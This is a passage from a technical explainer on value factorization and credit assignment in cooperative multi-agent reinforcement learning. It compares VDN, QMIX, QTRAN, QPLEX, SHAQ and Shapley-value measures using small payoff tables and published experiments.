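The mixer receives the state, so it can also undo a rescaling that varies with the state. Suppose again that two agents play Table A under a red or blue light that both can see, and that the state includes the light's colour. Agent 1's utilities could be 5 and 2 with a weight of 1 under red, and 0.5 and 0.2 with a weight of 10 under blue. The payoffs and the effect of agent 1's choice are the same under both colours, but a plot of agent 1's utility over time would rise or fall tenfold whenever the light changed.

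A spike in an agent's utility, like those in Sunehag and colleagues' Fetch plot, is fairly good evidence in VDN that the agent's own reward is near, but much weaker evidence in QMIX. VDN adds the two players' utilities, so only the other player's utility could cancel an arbitrary spike. A QMIX mixer can cancel it directly if its state includes both players' positions.

The freedom is limited because an agent's utilities depend on its history, while the mixer can undo only changes that can be determined from the state. It cannot compensate for a rescaling based on something the agent remembers but the state omits. In Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft battles, the state lists every unit's position, health and last action, so it covers most of what an agent observes at that moment, but not everything the agent may remember.

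In the opposite mismatch, the state contains something that the agent can't observe, so the agent's ranking of its actions can't depend on it. Suppose that action A is best for agent 1 under a red light and B under a blue one, but agent 1 can't see the light. Its utilities are then the same under both colours. The mixer can change how much those utilities affect the team value, but it can't reverse their order, so its estimate must be wrong for at least one colour. Rashid and colleagues give this as one reason QMIX may fail to represent the true team value when agents have only partial views.

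Rashid and colleagues plotted some of the mixers that training produced in two StarCraft battles and found them close to linear at nearly every step. In a battle between two large units and 64 small ones, a visible curve appeared only near the end. When a mixer is nearly linear, an agent's slope multiplied by its utility gap approximates the effect of a swap well. The curvature is harder to interpret, because replacing $\sigma$ with a more curved function made the learned mixers more curved but had little effect on how well the teams played.

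The same experiments are a reason not to infer from QMIX's success that the agents' contributions combine in complicated ways. With a one-layer linear mixer, QMIX did worse on two of the three battles tested. With two linear layers and no nonlinearity between them, it came close to full QMIX. The two linear versions can represent exactly the same mixtures, so Rashid and colleagues attribute most of the difference between them to the extra layer making the mixture easier to learn.

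### Table B: two fits that rank the actions in opposite ways

In QMIX, the size of a swap effect can depend on the partner's action, but its direction can't. If raising agent 1's utility raises the team's value when agent 2 plays A, it can't lower it when agent 2 plays B. Table B breaks this rule, so no monotonic mixer can reproduce it.

Training must settle for an approximation, and there are two natural candidates. One ranks A last for both agents, and the other ranks it first. With all nine joint actions equally common in the data, the best fit of each kind is:

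| | True payoff | A ranked last | A ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play A** | 8 | -8 | 8 |
| **Exactly one plays A** | -12 | -8 | -6 |
| **Neither plays A** | 0 | 0 | -6 |
| **Total squared error** | | 320 | 288 |
| **Agent 1's gain from playing A instead of B, if agent 2 plays A** | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| **Agent 1's gain from playing A instead of B, if agent 2 plays B** | -12 | -8 | 0 |

Both fits have a lower total squared error than VDN's best sum, whose error is about 455, but each does so by setting one of the two swap effects to zero. Someone who computed swap effects from the fit that ranks A last would conclude that agent 1's choice has no effect when agent 2 plays A, although that is when it has the largest effect.

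Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this table with the same random play as VDN. QMIX estimated -8.08 for every joint action that includes A and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the others, which is almost exactly the fit that ranks A last. Agent 1's utilities were -1.02 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.10 for C, and agent 2's were similar. The agents would play B and C, for a payoff of 0.

Son and colleagues attribute the failure to the monotonicity constraint, but this is only part of the explanation. The constraint rules out an exact fit but allows the one that ranks A first, which has the smaller error and selects AA. Every other ranking of the actions has an error of at least 288. Training evidently stopped at a local optimum, probably because A has the lower average payoff under random play, so early training pushes its utility down. Recovering would then mean passing through fits with larger errors.

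A monotonic fit can still lead to the right action when the payoffs are not monotonic. Rashid and colleagues give a milder example in which AA earns 2, AB and BA earn 1, and BB earns 8. The best monotonic fit estimates BB correctly and assigns 4/3 to the other three joint actions. The team correctly plays BB, but the estimate no longer shows that A is slightly better than B when the partner plays A.

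### When a poor choice sustains itself

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study which joint actions this kind of training can settle on. They analyse an "ideal QMIX" that always finds the monotonic fit with the smallest error. A joint action is a *stable point* if, when the team currently prefers it, the best fit under the resulting training data or loss weights gives utilities that select the same joint action again.

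One of their examples raises two payoffs in Table B, so that BB earns 3 and CC earns 5. AA still earns 8 and is still best. With uniform data, the fit that selects AA in the original table has a mean squared error of 32, compared with 35.56 for the fit that avoids A. After the change, the best fit that selects AA has an error of 45.56, while a fit that selects CC has 36.22, so even an ideal QMIX would choose CC. Raising the two payoffs therefore reverses both agents' rankings, even though the best team would never collect either payoff.

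Son and colleagues' run on Table B shows that real training does not always match the ideal version. Tao and colleagues adopt the assumption because they can't predict how the mixer's slopes will vary during training. Their examples therefore show that even a perfect optimizer would not fix the problem. A real training run can also fail where the ideal one would succeed.

As with VDN, the team's habits also shape its data. In Table B, A ranks first in the fit for a team that nearly always plays AA and last in the fit for one that nearly always plays BB, so both habits are stable. An observer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the agents avoid A because it is bad or because they have hardly ever tried it together.

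Tao and colleagues propose choosing actions in several rounds. After the first round, they replace each target with its improvement over the joint action just selected and set negative improvements to zero. In their modified table, the first round selects CC, for a payoff of 5. In the second round, AA has a target of 3 and every other joint action has a target of 0, which a monotonic mixer can represent. The second-round utilities are easier to interpret than ordinary ones because they concern improvement over a known baseline, CC. However, every agent needs to know the joint action from the previous round, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can count as a form of communication.

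On a hunting task with eight agents that penalized capturing prey alone, their method earned the highest returns. As the penalty grew, agents trained with the existing methods learned to avoid capturing prey at all and ended with returns near zero.

### Giving good joint actions more weight

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but changes the loss. The ordinary loss weights every joint action in the data equally. In one version of Weighted QMIX, a joint action gets a weight of 1 if it is the team's current choice or appears better than that choice, and a smaller weight $\alpha$ otherwise. A second network without the monotonic constraint learns the joint value, and its estimates determine which actions appear better.

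For Table B, suppose that $\alpha=0.1$ and the team currently plays AA. The best fit that ranks A first has a weighted error of 28.8, compared with about 116 for the best fit that ranks A last. Without weighting, the errors are 288 and 320, so weighting makes the right ranking much easier to keep. AA also has a weight of 1 when the team currently plays BB, because the unrestricted network gives AA a higher value.

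The fitted payoffs have not improved, though. Joint actions other than AA are still fitted at -6, whether their true payoff is -12 or 0. The method tolerates such errors by design, since it uses the monotonic part only to select an action. The unrestricted network is a better source for how much a swap would lower the payoff. On Table B, it could represent the fall from 8 to -12 exactly.

*Weighted QMIX* proves that, for two specific weightings, the weighted fit recovers the best joint action for any payoffs. Tao and colleagues dispute how much this guarantees in practice and construct a table in which the best joint action is not stable for any $\alpha$. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose AA earns 4, AB 3, BA -12 and BB 3, and the team plays AA. Ranking A first for agent 2 forces the fit to treat BA and BB as equal, which adds a weighted squared error of $112.5\alpha$.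 Ranking B first forces it to treat AA and AB as equal, which adds less than $\alpha$. Both errors shrink with $\alpha$, but the second stays smaller, so agent 2 ends up preferring B. The fitted team value is the same for AA and AB, so AA still ties for the best joint action by team value, but agent 2's own utilities select B.

### Fitting the payoffs and the utilities separately

Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, also has an unrestricted network for the joint value. It replaces the mixer with a sum of the agents' utilities. When every agent can see the full state, this sum must equal the joint value at the team's preferred joint action. For every other joint action, the sum must be at least as large as the joint value but need not be close to it. Penalties in the loss push training towards both conditions.

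QTRAN's joint network learned every payoff in Table B to within 0.02. Agent 1's utilities were 3.84 for A, -2.06 for B and -2.25 for C, and agent 2's were 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. Both agents choose A, so the team earns 8.

The game is symmetric, and the team's payoff falls by 20 points if either agent switches from AA. Yet the gap between the utilities of A and B is 5.90 for agent 1 and 1.87 for agent 2, as if agent 1's choice mattered three times as much. QTRAN's conditions allow this discrepancy because, on this table, they hold for any two positive gaps that total no more than 8. They also allow the utilities for AB to sum to 6.13 when the true payoff is -12, because the sum is larger than the payoff.

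QTRAN has had mixed results in practice. In Son and colleagues' version of the hunting task, predators earned 1 point for catching prey together and lost points for catching it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey, while at least one version of QTRAN learned to hunt. On StarCraft, Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent learners in relatively easy battles, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimizing QTRAN's penalty terms.

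Researchers also disagree about which team values QTRAN can represent. Son and colleagues designed it to factorize any team value that satisfies IGM. Amato points out that their proofs show only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, and that readers have mistaken this for a proof that it can represent every function that does.

### Representing every team value that satisfies IGM

QPLEX, introduced in 2021, goes further by letting the mixing weights depend on the joint action as well as the situation. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify the part of QPLEX that does the work and reduce it to a short formula. First rewrite each agent's utilities as *advantages*, $A_i=Q_i-\max Q_i$, so that its best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action a negative one. A simple version of their formula is then

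$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=b(\mathbf{h})+w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i(h_i,a_i),\qquad w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})>0$$

The bias $b$ is the value of the best joint action. If any agent departs from its best action, the sum is negative, and the positive factor $w$ can scale it to match any loss in the data. Baisero and colleagues prove that this form can represent exactly the team values that satisfy IGM.

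The formula fits Table B without error if both agents have an advantage of 0 for A and -1 for B or C, and $b=8$. The factor $w$ is 20 when exactly one agent plays A, which gives -12, and 4 when neither does, which gives 0. The formula then gives the correct effect for every swap, including the change of direction that QMIX could not represent.

The advantages could have had almost any values. For example, if agent 2's were -100 for B and -5 for C, different values of $w$ would give the same payoffs. A more flexible mixer can therefore make the team value more accurate but leave the utilities less determined, because it can compensate for more kinds of change in them.

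Even the ranking of an agent's actions below its best one is unreliable. Suppose that an agent's three actions earn the team 10, 9 and 0 points while its teammates play their best actions. Advantages of 0, -1 and -10 fit these payoffs with $w=1$ for every action, but so do advantages of 0, -10 and -1, with $w=0.1$ for the middle action and $w=10$ for the worst. The advantages therefore identify only the best action, whereas a QMIX mixer that fitted these payoffs would have to rank all three correctly.

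In methods like those of Baisero and colleagues, IGM fixes only which action has the highest utility. Their statement that a utility "merely represents an ordering over actions" is therefore too strong for these methods.

The utilities that agents learn depend on details of training. Baisero and colleagues' best-performing methods, called Q+FIX, start from an ordinary VDN or QMIX estimate and add a learned correction. As in QPLEX, they stop gradients from flowing back to the agents through the advantages in the correction. In the VDN-based version, each utility is therefore updated in the same way as in plain VDN, while the correction learns to remove the remaining error. The utilities stop changing once they and the correction together fit the data, so their final values depend partly on how much of the fitting the correction has done by then.

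Sometimes the researchers also penalized large corrections during roughly the first 5% of training, so that the VDN or QMIX part would learn first. This penalty probably keeps the VDN-based version's utilities closer to the average effects that plain VDN learns, at least early in training.

None of this was a defect for Baisero and colleagues' purpose. In tests on nine StarCraft scenarios with five runs each, their methods did slightly better than QPLEX overall and learned more stably. In the smallest battles with Protoss, one of the game's three factions, the VDN-based version used about 20,000 mixer parameters, while QPLEX used 135,000.

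## Do learned utilities match what each agent contributed?

Learned utilities match contributions well in games like Table A, where each agent's choice adds its own points. When agents depend on each other, the answer varies with how contribution is defined, and the usual definitions disagree even on tiny games. Researchers have found workable ways to measure contributions in larger games, but direct evidence on utilities is more limited. It consists mainly of a few scenes that the designers of one method chose and interpreted themselves.

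### What counts as a contribution

Suppose two agents each choose to act or wait, and the team earns 10 points if both act and nothing otherwise. Neither agent can earn anything alone, so there is no obvious way to divide the 10 points when both act.

For a team result $G$ and a default action $d_i$, the difference reward, which goes back to Wolpert and Tumer (2001), is

$$D_i(\mathbf{a})=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(d_i,a_{-i})$$

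If the default action is to wait, each of the two agents gets a credit of 10, for a total of 20, twice what the team earned. Mahjoub and colleagues point out that any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's result. This is because the agent's own action can't affect the subtracted term. The difference reward is therefore useful for training whether or not the credits add up to what the team earned.

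COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a training method from 2018, uses the agent's usual behaviour as the baseline instead of a default action. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and subtracts the average team value over the actions that agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ might have chosen:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a})=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big)$$

If each agent acts half the time, the average is 5, so each agent gets 10 - 5 = 5. If each acts 90% of the time, each gets 1, and if both always act, each gets 0. Both agents are indispensable in all three cases, but their credit shrinks as they act more often, because COMA's credit measures whether an action was better than what the agent usually does. This credit always averages zero over the agent's own policy, so that average can't rank agents. *SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) classifies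 this credit as the contribution of an agent that joins the team last, and notes that such credits are unlikely to add up to the team value.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, considers every order in which the agents could join:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $v(S)$ is what a *coalition* (a group of agents) $S$ earns without the others, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. In the acting game, the first agent to join adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each agent comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 5. Shapley values add up to the full team's result minus the result with nobody present. An agent that never changes any coalition's result gets 0, and two agents with the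 same effect on every coalition get the same credit.

A VDN trained on uniform data learns different utilities for each agent, 3.75 for acting and -1.25 for waiting. Acting has an average payoff of 5 and waiting an average payoff of 0, and the formula that Wang, Ren and colleagues derived for VDN subtracts half the overall average, or 1.25, from each. When both agents act, their utilities add up to 7.5, although the team earns 10.

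The table shows all of these measures for the acting game and for joint action AA in Tables A and B. The default action, which also stands in for an absent agent, is to wait in the acting game and to play B in Tables A and B. The VDN figures are calculated with the arbitrary constants $w_i$ set to zero.

| Credit (agent 1, agent 2) | Acting game, both act | Table A, both play A | Table B, both play A |
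|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference reward** | 10, 10 | 3, 4 | 20, 20 |
| **COMA, uniform policies** | 5, 5 | 1.5, 2 | 13.33, 13.33 |
| **Shapley value** | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **VDN utility, uniform data** | 3.75, 3.75 | 4.75, 5.25 | -3.11, -3.11 |
| **VDN utility minus that of the default** | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | -1.33, -1.33 |

In Table A, the utility gaps equal both the difference rewards and the Shapley values. The Shapley values total 7, not 10, because the team still earns 3 when both agents play B. In Table B, all three measures give the agents positive credit for playing A, but VDN learns a lower utility for A than for B.

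Three rows show a 5 for the acting game, each for a different reason. COMA's credit averages over the agent's own choices, with the partner acting. The Shapley value averages over the partner being present or absent. The VDN gap averages over the partner's choices in the training data, where the partner acted half the time. If both agents act 90% of the time instead, the VDN gap rises to 9, COMA's credit falls to 1, and the Shapley value stays at 5.

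The default can matter as much as the formula. In the acting game, both difference rewards would be 0 if acting were the default. The statement "Agent 2 contributed 10 points" is therefore incomplete without what agent 2 would otherwise have done.

### Removing agents from longer games

In a payoff table, the result without an agent is easy to look up. In a longer game, someone has to play it again without the agent. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimated Shapley values this way. There are $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ agents, and chance affects each game, so an exact calculation needs many games for every coalition. The researchers sampled instead. For each agent, they repeatedly picked a random coalition that included it, played one game with that coalition and one without the agent, and averaged the difference in team reward:

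$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(r^m_{+i}-r^m_{-i}\big)$$

With $M=1000$ pairs of games per agent, this took about ten hours for five agents on a six-core desktop processor. Shuffling the agents and taking those that come before agent $i$ samples each coalition with its weight in Shapley's formula. With three or more agents, picking every coalition with equal probability gives a different average.

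In the first experiments, three predators chased a faster prey. The researchers trained five teams and counted catches over 2,000 games for each team. Although all three predators moved at the same speed, some caught the prey more often than others, and their average Shapley values followed the same order. When the researchers set the predators' speeds to 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the values again followed the order of catches. The sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average in the first experiment and by 8% for the two faster predators in the second. The difference was 53% for the slowest predator, whose value was so close to zero that even a small error was a large percentage of it.

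However, catches are an imperfect measure of contribution. A predator that drives the prey towards a teammate may never catch anything, and a good measure of its contribution should then differ from its number of catches. Heuillet and colleagues recognize this problem in another context, observing that rewarding only the agent that contributed most would overlook strategies in which every agent was critical.

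Their other test used Harvest, a game in which six agents collect apples from trees that stop producing if the agents strip them bare. Five agents had similar Shapley values, and the sixth had a value near zero. The researchers saw this agent wandering without harvesting and sometimes hitting the edge of the map. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450, and the other agents' values barely changed.

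This is stronger evidence than a matching rank order, because the near-zero value led to a prediction that could have failed. But the original calculation had already measured the difference between games where the agent played and games where it stood still, so the new test mainly confirmed that standing still was a fair substitute for being absent.

Most simulators can't remove an agent halfway through a game, so Heuillet and colleagues tested three substitutes for an absent agent's actions: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the actions of a randomly chosen agent in the coalition. In Harvest, the Shapley values for doing nothing and for copying differed by 73.1 points on average, a large difference given that five equal contributors to a reward of 450 would get 90 each. The values for copying and for acting at random differed by only 20.5. Under both of these substitutes, the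 absent agent keeps moving and can ruin trees or run into walls, which lowers the reward of most coalitions. The researchers therefore recommend doing nothing where the game allows it. Mahjoub and colleagues add that even an idle agent can get in its teammates' way and still appears in their observations.

Another complication is that the remaining agents learned to play in a full team, so two of six agents playing Harvest alone may do much worse than two agents trained as a pair. Values of this kind describe what an agent adds to these particular trained policies, which is usually what an observer wants to know, but they don't describe what the task requires.

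Heuillet and colleagues also warn that their Shapley values cannot explain a single game or a single action. Each value is an average over many games, and chance makes any two games hard to compare. An operator therefore can't use these values to find out which robot caused yesterday's failure. The values also can't confirm what a utility seems to show at a given moment, because a utility changes at every step, while an agent has only one Shapley value for all the sampled games.

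### Measuring one step at a time

Mahjoub and colleagues compare single steps instead of whole games. At each step, they copy the simulator once for every agent. In agent $i$'s copy, that agent does nothing and its teammates act as planned. The agent's importance is the average loss in immediate team reward over $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t-r_t^{-i}\big)$$

The computing time for copying grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas an exact Shapley calculation took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents. Copying also removes much of the difficulty that Heuillet and colleagues had with single games, because both versions of a step start from the same situation.

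The researchers tested the importance measure on a foraging game and a simulated warehouse. Both simulators record which agent earned each reward, but the agents never see this record. For VDN teams with four agents, the pairwise correlations among an agent's importance, Shapley value and hidden individual reward were all at least 0.98. In a version of the foraging game where agents had fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, the importance measure also ranked them in the expected order. The Shapley value was somewhat more consistent than the importance measure at ranking agents in the same order as their individual rewards.

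These high correlations are partly to be expected, because the calculation recovers a robot's individual reward almost by definition. In the warehouse, the team earns a reward when a robot makes a delivery, and that reward disappears if the robot does nothing at that step. The acting game would be a harder test. Each agent's importance there is 10 while its Shapley value is 5, because importance is measured only by removing an agent from the full team.

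A comparison over one step also misses delayed effects. In Fetch, doing nothing instead of dropping off an object loses 5 points immediately, although the player could drop it off a moment later. Doing nothing during the walk to the drop point loses no points at that step, even though the drop-off depends on the walk. Mahjoub and colleagues note that the best strategy in one of the StarCraft-style battles requires some marines to die early. Dead marines can't add to the team's reward, so their measured importance is low even if their deaths help the team win.

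The researchers trained VDN and QMIX teams, but they compared importance with Shapley values and individual rewards, not with the teams' utilities. The measurements do show that agents' actual contributions in a VDN team can be very uneven. In a foraging run without parameter sharing between agents, a few agents did most of the work.

### Utilities designed to be Shapley values

Wang, Gu and colleagues designed a factorization method, SHAQ, instead of measuring contributions after training. Its utilities are supposed to be Shapley values from the start.

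For any coalition $C$, they define agent $i$'s contribution as the rise in the coalition's best achievable value when the agent joins with action $a_i$:

$$\Phi_i(s,a_i\mid C)=\max_{\mathbf{a}_C}Q\big(s,\mathbf{a}_{C\cup\{i\}}\big)-\max_{\mathbf{a}_C}Q\big(s,\mathbf{a}_C\big)$$

The *Markov Shapley value* of the action is the average of these contributions over all coalitions, weighted as in Shapley's formula. It differs from the Shapley value that Heuillet and colleagues measured because it assumes every coalition plays as well as it can.

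The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, that two separate coalitions always do at least as well together as apart, and that an agent's policy doesn't depend on who else is in its coalition. Real tasks can break all three assumptions. A second robot in a narrow corridor may reduce what the first can achieve, and one of the researchers' own test games penalizes failed captures. SHAQ also trains only on the full team's reward, so it has no data on what the hypothetical smaller coalitions in the definition would earn.

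In practice, SHAQ is a modest change to VDN. Its error for one recorded step is

$$r+\gamma\sum_i\max_{a_i'}Q_i(s',a_i')-\sum_i\delta_i(s,a_i)\,Q_i(s,a_i)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The factor $\delta_i$ is 1 if the agent took the action with its highest utility and otherwise comes from a small network. VDN is the special case in which every $\delta_i$ is 1. In a StarCraft battle of five marines against six, SHAQ's learned factor settled at 1.1029, so its training error there was very close to VDN's.

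If every agent takes its best action, one solution of the theory's equations gives each of the $n$ agents exactly $1/n$ of the team value, whatever its role. Wang, Gu and colleagues present this as an extremely fair way to assign credit.

In the acting game, an equal split gives each agent 5, which matches the Shapley value. But suppose two agents work separately, one earning 9 points and the other 1. This game also satisfies all three assumptions, but its Shapley values are 9 and 1, while an equal split would still give each agent 5. The equations require the agents' shares to add up to 1, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 meet that requirement too. Equal shares are therefore an additional choice, and in this game they contradict the definition they are supposed to implement.

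The contradiction is clearest for a *dummy*, an agent that adds nothing to any coalition. Its Shapley value is 0, but every action it takes is optimal, so the equal split gives it a full share. To allow for dummies, Wang, Gu and colleagues write each agent's value as

$$Q_i(s,a_i)=w_i(s,a_i)\,Q(s,\mathbf{a})-b_i(s)$$

with $w_i>0$, $b_i\ge 0$ and $\sum_i b_i/w_i=0$. A sum of non-negative terms can be zero only if every term is zero, so these conditions force every $b_i$ to be 0. A dummy could then have a value of 0 only if the whole team's value were 0.

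The training error does not favour equal shares either. When all agents take their best actions, every $\delta_i$ is 1 and the error is the same as VDN's, so credit can move between agents without changing it. If trained agents end up with nearly equal utilities, a more likely reason is that SHAQ uses one network for all of them.

### What SHAQ's utilities looked like in play

Wang, Gu and colleagues checked the utilities by looking at scenes from two games. In Predator-Prey, eight predators hunt eight randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The team earns 10 points when two predators capture a prey together and loses points when one tries alone. The researchers report these utilities for six predators in two scenes:

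| What the agents were doing | Utilities |
|---|---|
| **Capturing a prey together** | 4.29 and 4.06 |
| **Standing near a prey but not capturing it** | 3.29 and 3.12 |
| **Far from any prey** | 2.47 and 2.84 |

They conclude that the credits reflect the agents' contributions and that agents acting optimally get nearly equal credit. The order is sensible, but any decent prediction of future reward would produce the same order, because a predator near a prey is closer to the next 10 points. The two distant predators were contributing nothing at the time, yet their utilities were more than half those of the pair making the capture.

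The researchers also examined a StarCraft battle of three marines against three. To include poor actions, they made the agents choose at random 80% of the time. One marine faced away from the enemy, which was out of its range, and had a utility of 0.84. The researchers describe this as around 0 and treat the marine as nearly a dummy. Of the two marines that were fighting, the one with less health had the higher utility. The researchers attribute this to the heavier fire it was taking. The opposite result would have been as easy to explain, since a badly damaged marine is likely to die soon and so earn the team less.

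When all the marines took their best actions, SHAQ's utilities were almost identical, as the theory predicts. But the utilities of VDN, QMIX and QPLEX were also almost identical, which surprised the researchers. This scene therefore can't show that SHAQ's utilities have a special meaning.

The methods did differ in a larger battle of eight units against nine. Under optimal actions, SHAQ again gave nearly equal utilities, while VDN's were no longer equal. QMIX and QPLEX gave the lowest utility to the unit that was *kiting*, or retreating from pursuing enemies to keep them at a distance. Wang, Gu and colleagues object that kiting is important to the team's tactics.

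The researchers then looked at scenes in which some units acted poorly. In SHAQ's scene, a unit that had fled the battle had a utility near 0, while two that were fighting had nearly equal utilities. In QMIX's scene, the fleeing unit had the highest utility and the fighting units the lowest. In VDN's scene, an idle unit also had a utility near 0. The researchers call this a coincidence, although they count the same result as confirmation for SHAQ.

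The kiting example shows why a low utility shouldn't be read as a small contribution, but it isn't evidence that QMIX misjudged the unit. A QMIX mixer can compensate for any rescaling of one agent's utilities, so comparing utilities between agents isn't meaningful. The swap effect computed with the mixer would have been a fairer test of what QMIX had learned about the unit.

SHAQ's equal utilities are not obviously more informative. If every well-trained agent has the same utility whatever its role, an observer can't use the utilities to tell a unit that kites several enemies from one that merely follows the group. The researchers note that equal values don't imply that two agents are interchangeable. They could have measured the kiting unit's contribution by replaying the battle with that unit standing still and counting how often the team won.

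The scenes also come from different teams playing different games, and the researchers judged each unit's contribution by eye. A handful of scenes is too few to estimate how often the utilities would have misled an observer.

### Moving credit while the team's reward stays the same

*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, which changes the credit directly and holds everything else fixed. The experiment uses IMAP, the paper's method for games in which the team learns the result only at the end.

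IMAP compares finished games to learn an estimated team reward for every step. This estimate is a weighted sum of one local reward per agent. Each agent's policy learns mainly from its own local reward, and another network, the *critic*, estimates the value of the whole team's situation.

As in VDN, credit can move between the agents without changing the weighted sum. Bui and colleagues tested the effect in a small relay game with two agents and four decisions. They froze ten trained models and shifted the agents' local values in two ways. Neither shift changed the estimated team reward, the agents' policies or the critic, but both changed the direction of the next policy update. On a normalized scale, this change averaged 0.115 when they shifted only the local action values and 0.006 when they also shifted the local state values. The first is 19 times the second, as their equations predicted.

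Moving credit between agents never changes how a VDN team acts, but in IMAP it can affect what the agents learn. Suppose agent 1's local reward includes an arbitrary bonus in certain situations, and an equal penalty for agent 2 cancels it in the team's reward. Agent 1 can then learn to steer towards those situations, although the team gains nothing from them. A shift that is the same in every situation doesn't have this effect. The researchers' error bound therefore depends only on how much the mismatch between an agent's local action values and state values varies from state to state.

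The relay results concern the direction of a single update, not how well the teams played afterwards. In full training runs on nine StarCraft scenarios, agents that learned from local credit won between 0.48 and 3.66 percentage points more often than agents that all learned from the same team signal. Local values can therefore be useful for training even though the team's reward doesn't determine them uniquely, and a good win rate doesn't prove that they measure each agent's contribution.

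Methods can also assign credit without local values. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) examine how one agent's action changes its teammates' policies. In their introductory example, player 1 steps on a key that opens a lock on player 2's path to the target. Player 2's policy then puts more probability on that path, and player 1 gets credit for making the choice clearer.

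To calculate this credit, the researchers apply the agents' chosen actions one at a time, in different orders. After each action, they measure how much more certain the policies of the agents yet to act have become. They average these changes over the orders, much as in a Shapley value. A second version measures whether an action makes the teammates' preferences more alike.

Selmonaj and colleagues compared these effects with changes in the value function. They found that helpful actions sometimes made teammates more certain and sometimes kept their options open. A rise in certainty alone therefore does not show that an action helped. Judging that also requires knowing which kind of effect is useful in the task, and the value function is one source of that information.

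Comparing a critic's value function with the policy doesn't directly test VDN or QMIX utilities, because in a cooperative team the value function is a single estimate for the whole team. The critic and the policy also come from the same training run. If the critic is wrong about the game, a policy that learned from it may be wrong in the same way, so the two could agree without either reflecting the reward the team will receive. Checking either against that reward requires playing the game.

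### How to check a team's utilities

Anyone with access to a trained team and a simulator can test a claim such as "agent 2 contributed most here". The first two checks below show whether the utilities support the claim, and the other two compare it with what happens in the game.

1. *Retrain the team with several random seeds.* Give all the trained teams the same recorded situations and compare their utilities. If agent 2 has the highest utility in some teams and the lowest in others, the comparison between agents may be arbitrary. It may also be real, since different teams can settle on different roles. Heuillet and colleagues' predators contributed unequally even though they had identical abilities. Agreement between seeds isn't proof either, because a shared network can make all the teams' utilities similar for reasons unrelated to contribution.

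2. *Change the utilities without changing the team value.* For VDN, add a constant to all of one agent's utilities and subtract it from another's. For QMIX, multiply one agent's utilities by ten and divide its first-layer mixing weights by ten. Neither change needs any retraining. If the claim is no longer true afterwards, it was never about the game. A claim that "agent 2 has the highest utility" will usually fail this check, while VDN's utility gaps and QMIX's swap effects pass it.

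3. *Swap one action and play on.* Copy the simulator at the moment in question, along with any memory that the agents' networks carry. In one copy, let all agents act as they did. In the other, replace agent 2's action with a stated default. Then let every agent follow its usual policy to the end of the game in both copies and compare the discounted team rewards. Use the same random numbers in both copies where possible, repeat the comparison many times, and average. Unlike the one-step measure of Mahjoub and colleagues, this includes delayed effects.

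4. *Compare the measured effect with the learned one.* For VDN, the learned effect is the utility gap between the actual action and the default. For QMIX, it is the swap effect computed with the mixer. Repeat the comparison in many situations, including some in which the team plays badly, and check both the sign and the size. Trying a second default will show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

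If the claim concerns a whole game, the observer should replace the agent's actions throughout the game, as Heuillet and colleagues did, rather than make a single swap. The observer should then average over many games.

For VDN teams trained on uniform data, the last two checks would give different results in each of the small games. In Table A, the utility gaps predict the effect of a swap exactly. In the acting game, the gaps have the right sign but are half the correct size. In Table B, the sign is wrong, because swapping A for B at AA loses the team 20 points while the utilities predict a gain of 1.33.

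## Can a mixing network be built so that its outputs are readable?

Designers can build a mixing network whose calculation a person can follow, but the parts of that calculation don't measure what each agent contributed. Four designs from 2022 to 2026 replace QMIX's opaque mixer, or the agents' own networks, with parts that people are meant to read. In all four, training fits the parts to the team value, and many different sets of parts fit it equally well. None of the designers compared the displayed credits with each agent's measured contribution.

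The case for readable structure is still good. Anyone who explains an ordinary neural network after training has to approximate it, and the approximation may be wrong. If the network is a sum of a few curves, a plot of those curves shows exactly what it computes. An engineer could see from the plot that the team value barely responds to one agent over some range, and look for the reason.

Yuanyang Zhu and Chunlin Chen of Nanjing University are co-authors of all four papers, so the evidence below doesn't come from independent groups.

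### NA2Q: a curve for each agent and a surface for each pair

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, built a mixer from a generalized additive model, which makes a prediction by adding up separate functions of its inputs:

$$Q_{tot}=f_0(s)+\sum_{i}\alpha_i f_i(Q_i)+\sum_{i<j}\alpha_{ij}f_{ij}(Q_i,Q_j)$$

Each $f_i$ or $f_{ij}$ is a small neural network called a *shape function*. An attention mechanism computes the weights $\alpha$ from the state and from compressed codes of the agents' histories. The weights are positive and sum to 1.

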